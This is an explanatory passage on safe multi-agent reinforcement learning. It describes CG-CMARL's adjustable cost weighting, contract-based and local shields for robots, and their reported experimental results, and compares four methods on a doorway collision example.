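CG-CMARL also offers a way to reduce conservatism that doesn't depend on its messages. Because it learns reward and cost separately, the designer can change $\lambda$ without retraining. In the paper's example, a riskier action has a reward value of 10 and a cost value of −5, while a safer one has values of 9 and −1. The agent chooses the riskier action when $\lambda$ is below 0.25 and the safer one when it is above. The designer can test several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that earns the most reward within the budget.

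The cost estimates make the agents somewhat too cautious, because they predict the cost that would follow if the agents ignored cost from the next step onwards. A robot approaching a crossing is therefore penalised early for a crash that it would avoid by braking one step later.

In the experiments, 3, 4, 6 or 10 agents had to cover an equal number of landmarks without overlapping. With three agents and $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 1, one trained model covered 70 to 82 per cent of the landmarks at 93 to 99 per cent safety. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues report that, at every team size, the best settings matched or exceeded the coverage of five other methods, including MAPPO-Lagrangian, at any given level of safety.

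The advantage was smaller with ten agents. Unconstrained MAPPO reached similar coverage at some settings, although its results varied more. The experimenters also shrank the agents in large teams to prevent overcrowding. Agents in a team of ten had a radius 37 per cent smaller than those in a team of four, which made collisions easier to avoid.

Very low and very high values of $\lambda$ were both harmful. With $\lambda$ near zero, several agents headed for the same landmark, which lowered coverage and caused collisions. With $\lambda$ at 5 or more, agents moved erratically to escape predicted collisions and sometimes caused new ones.

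The method assumes that each agent's movement depends only on its own action. This holds in the test task, where agents pass through one another and a collision only adds cost. Robots that share a payload or bounce off each other break this assumption. The convergence proof also assumes strong duality and a policy that stays strictly below the constraint limit. No such policy can exist in the experiments, because they set the limit at zero collisions.

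### Shields that block an action before it happens

E2C, SafeDiSTL and CG-CMARL make violations less likely, but none of them stops an agent from carrying out a dangerous action. A shield does this by checking actions against a model of what could happen next. It either removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. For example, if a robot's policy selects "enter" while a collision is possible, a replacing shield sends "wait" to the motors instead.

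A central shield can prevent joint safety violations with little loss. At the doorway, it could let either robot enter alone and change one robot's action only when both choose to enter. But it must receive both choices before either robot moves, so each robot is in effect sending an intent message to a central computer.

Local shields avoid this but are more cautious. Each one restricts a single robot, and every combination of actions the shields permit must be safe. If each shield has to allow for anything the other robot might do, it can never let its own robot enter, because the other might enter too. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) recovers some of the lost behaviour by giving the agents a contract, a set of promises about how each will act. If robot 2 promises never to enter, robot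 1's shield can let it through. This is the convention from the doorway example, with a proof of safety and a mechanism that enforces it.

Before training, the program certifies a contract in two steps. First, it checks that the promises together imply the safety rule for the whole team. Then it looks for the states from which the agents can always keep their promises. It starts with every state in the model and removes those in which an agent has already broken a promise. It then removes any state where it can't give each agent a set of permitted actions such that every combination leads to a remaining state. For example, it might remove a state in which two robots are too close together to brake in time. It repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. If the starting state remains, the contract is safe.

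Several contracts may pass, and some allow better teamwork than others. During training, the program tries them in blocks of episodes and increasingly uses those with the highest recent reward. It switches only between episodes, so the guarantee holds throughout. The agents do not need to exchange messages within an episode, but each must know which contract is in force and be able to work out its permitted actions from what it observes.

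In one test task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a runner crosses to the goal. An ordinary local shield must allow for the possibility that a holder walks away and traps the runner, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. The runner can cross under a contract in which both holders promise to stay until the runner arrives. No ordinary local shield could enforce the chosen safety rule in three of the six tasks, including this one. In the other three, Adalat and colleagues report that contracts raised reward close to that of a shielded team under joint control.

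### What a shield must know

A shield is only as reliable as its model. A contract shield's model lists a finite set of states, the next states possible after each joint action, and which states are unsafe. It does not need exact probabilities or rewards. If the model omits a possible event, such as a robot skidding on a wet floor, the safety proof does not cover it. The shield blocks actions unnecessarily if the model includes events that cannot happen.

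In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out that designers seldom know the safety-relevant dynamics. They propose a single-agent shield that works with a range of possible transition probabilities. This range can be estimated from samples, in which case the shield's guarantee holds with high probability instead of with certainty.

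*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) shows that limited observation is another source of caution, using agents that cannot communicate. The agents chose at random among the permitted actions on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. A "view" of 2 means that an agent sees everything within two cells. A shield failure means that the shield had no action it could guarantee to be safe.

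| Agents and view | Shield | Collisions | All reached target | Shield failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | None | 72.7% | 27.3% | – |
| 2 agents, view 2 | Strict | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 2 agents, view 2 | Permissive | 0% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 agents, view 0 | Permissive | 0% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 agents, view 1 | Permissive | 0% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| 3 agents, view 2 | Permissive | 0% | 53.3% | 2.2% |

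The strict and permissive shields were equally safe, but the strict one often forced agents to stay in place. Its caution came from its design, since the agents had the same view under both shields. The permissive shield failed often only when the agents could not see enough. In that case, messages about position could help by widening the agents' view, even without information about plans.

A shield also protects agents while they learn. In another test on a 3 × 3 grid, Yang and Yoshida trained two agents under each shield, and neither team collided during training. Agents trained under the permissive shield reached their targets more often than agents that learned from a collision penalty. Agents trained under the strict shield did only slightly better than agents that moved at random under it, because they could hardly move enough to learn anything.

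### The four methods at the doorway

The doorway example distinguishes these remedies because we know the highest success rate possible with and without communication. Robots can succeed in at most 50 per cent of encounters if they stay silent, and in up to 75 per cent if they share their needs.

| Method | Failure it addresses | Messages while acting | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
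| E2C | Weak exploration | None | 50% |
| SafeDiSTL | Misplaced blame | None | 50% |
| CG-CMARL | Missing information and clashing choices | Several rounds per step | 75% |
| Contract shield | Unsafe final action | None within an episode | 50% |

E2C could keep the robots trying the doorway long enough to discover that one of them should always go first. SafeDiSTL would help less, because two robots that enter from opposite sides influence the collision equally and so receive equal blame. CG-CMARL reaches 75 per cent only if the pair's functions take both robots' needs as input and the robots can break ties. Of the four, only the contract shield rules out a collision from the start of training, provided that its model is correct.

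A shield could also make an intent message reliable. Suppose a contract lets robot 2 enter only after robot 1 reports that it doesn't need the doorway. Robot 1's shield then stops robot 1 from entering during that encounter, so it can't act against its report. Success would rise to 75 per cent, and a lost message would only make robot 2 wait. Adalat and colleagues did not test contracts that include messages.
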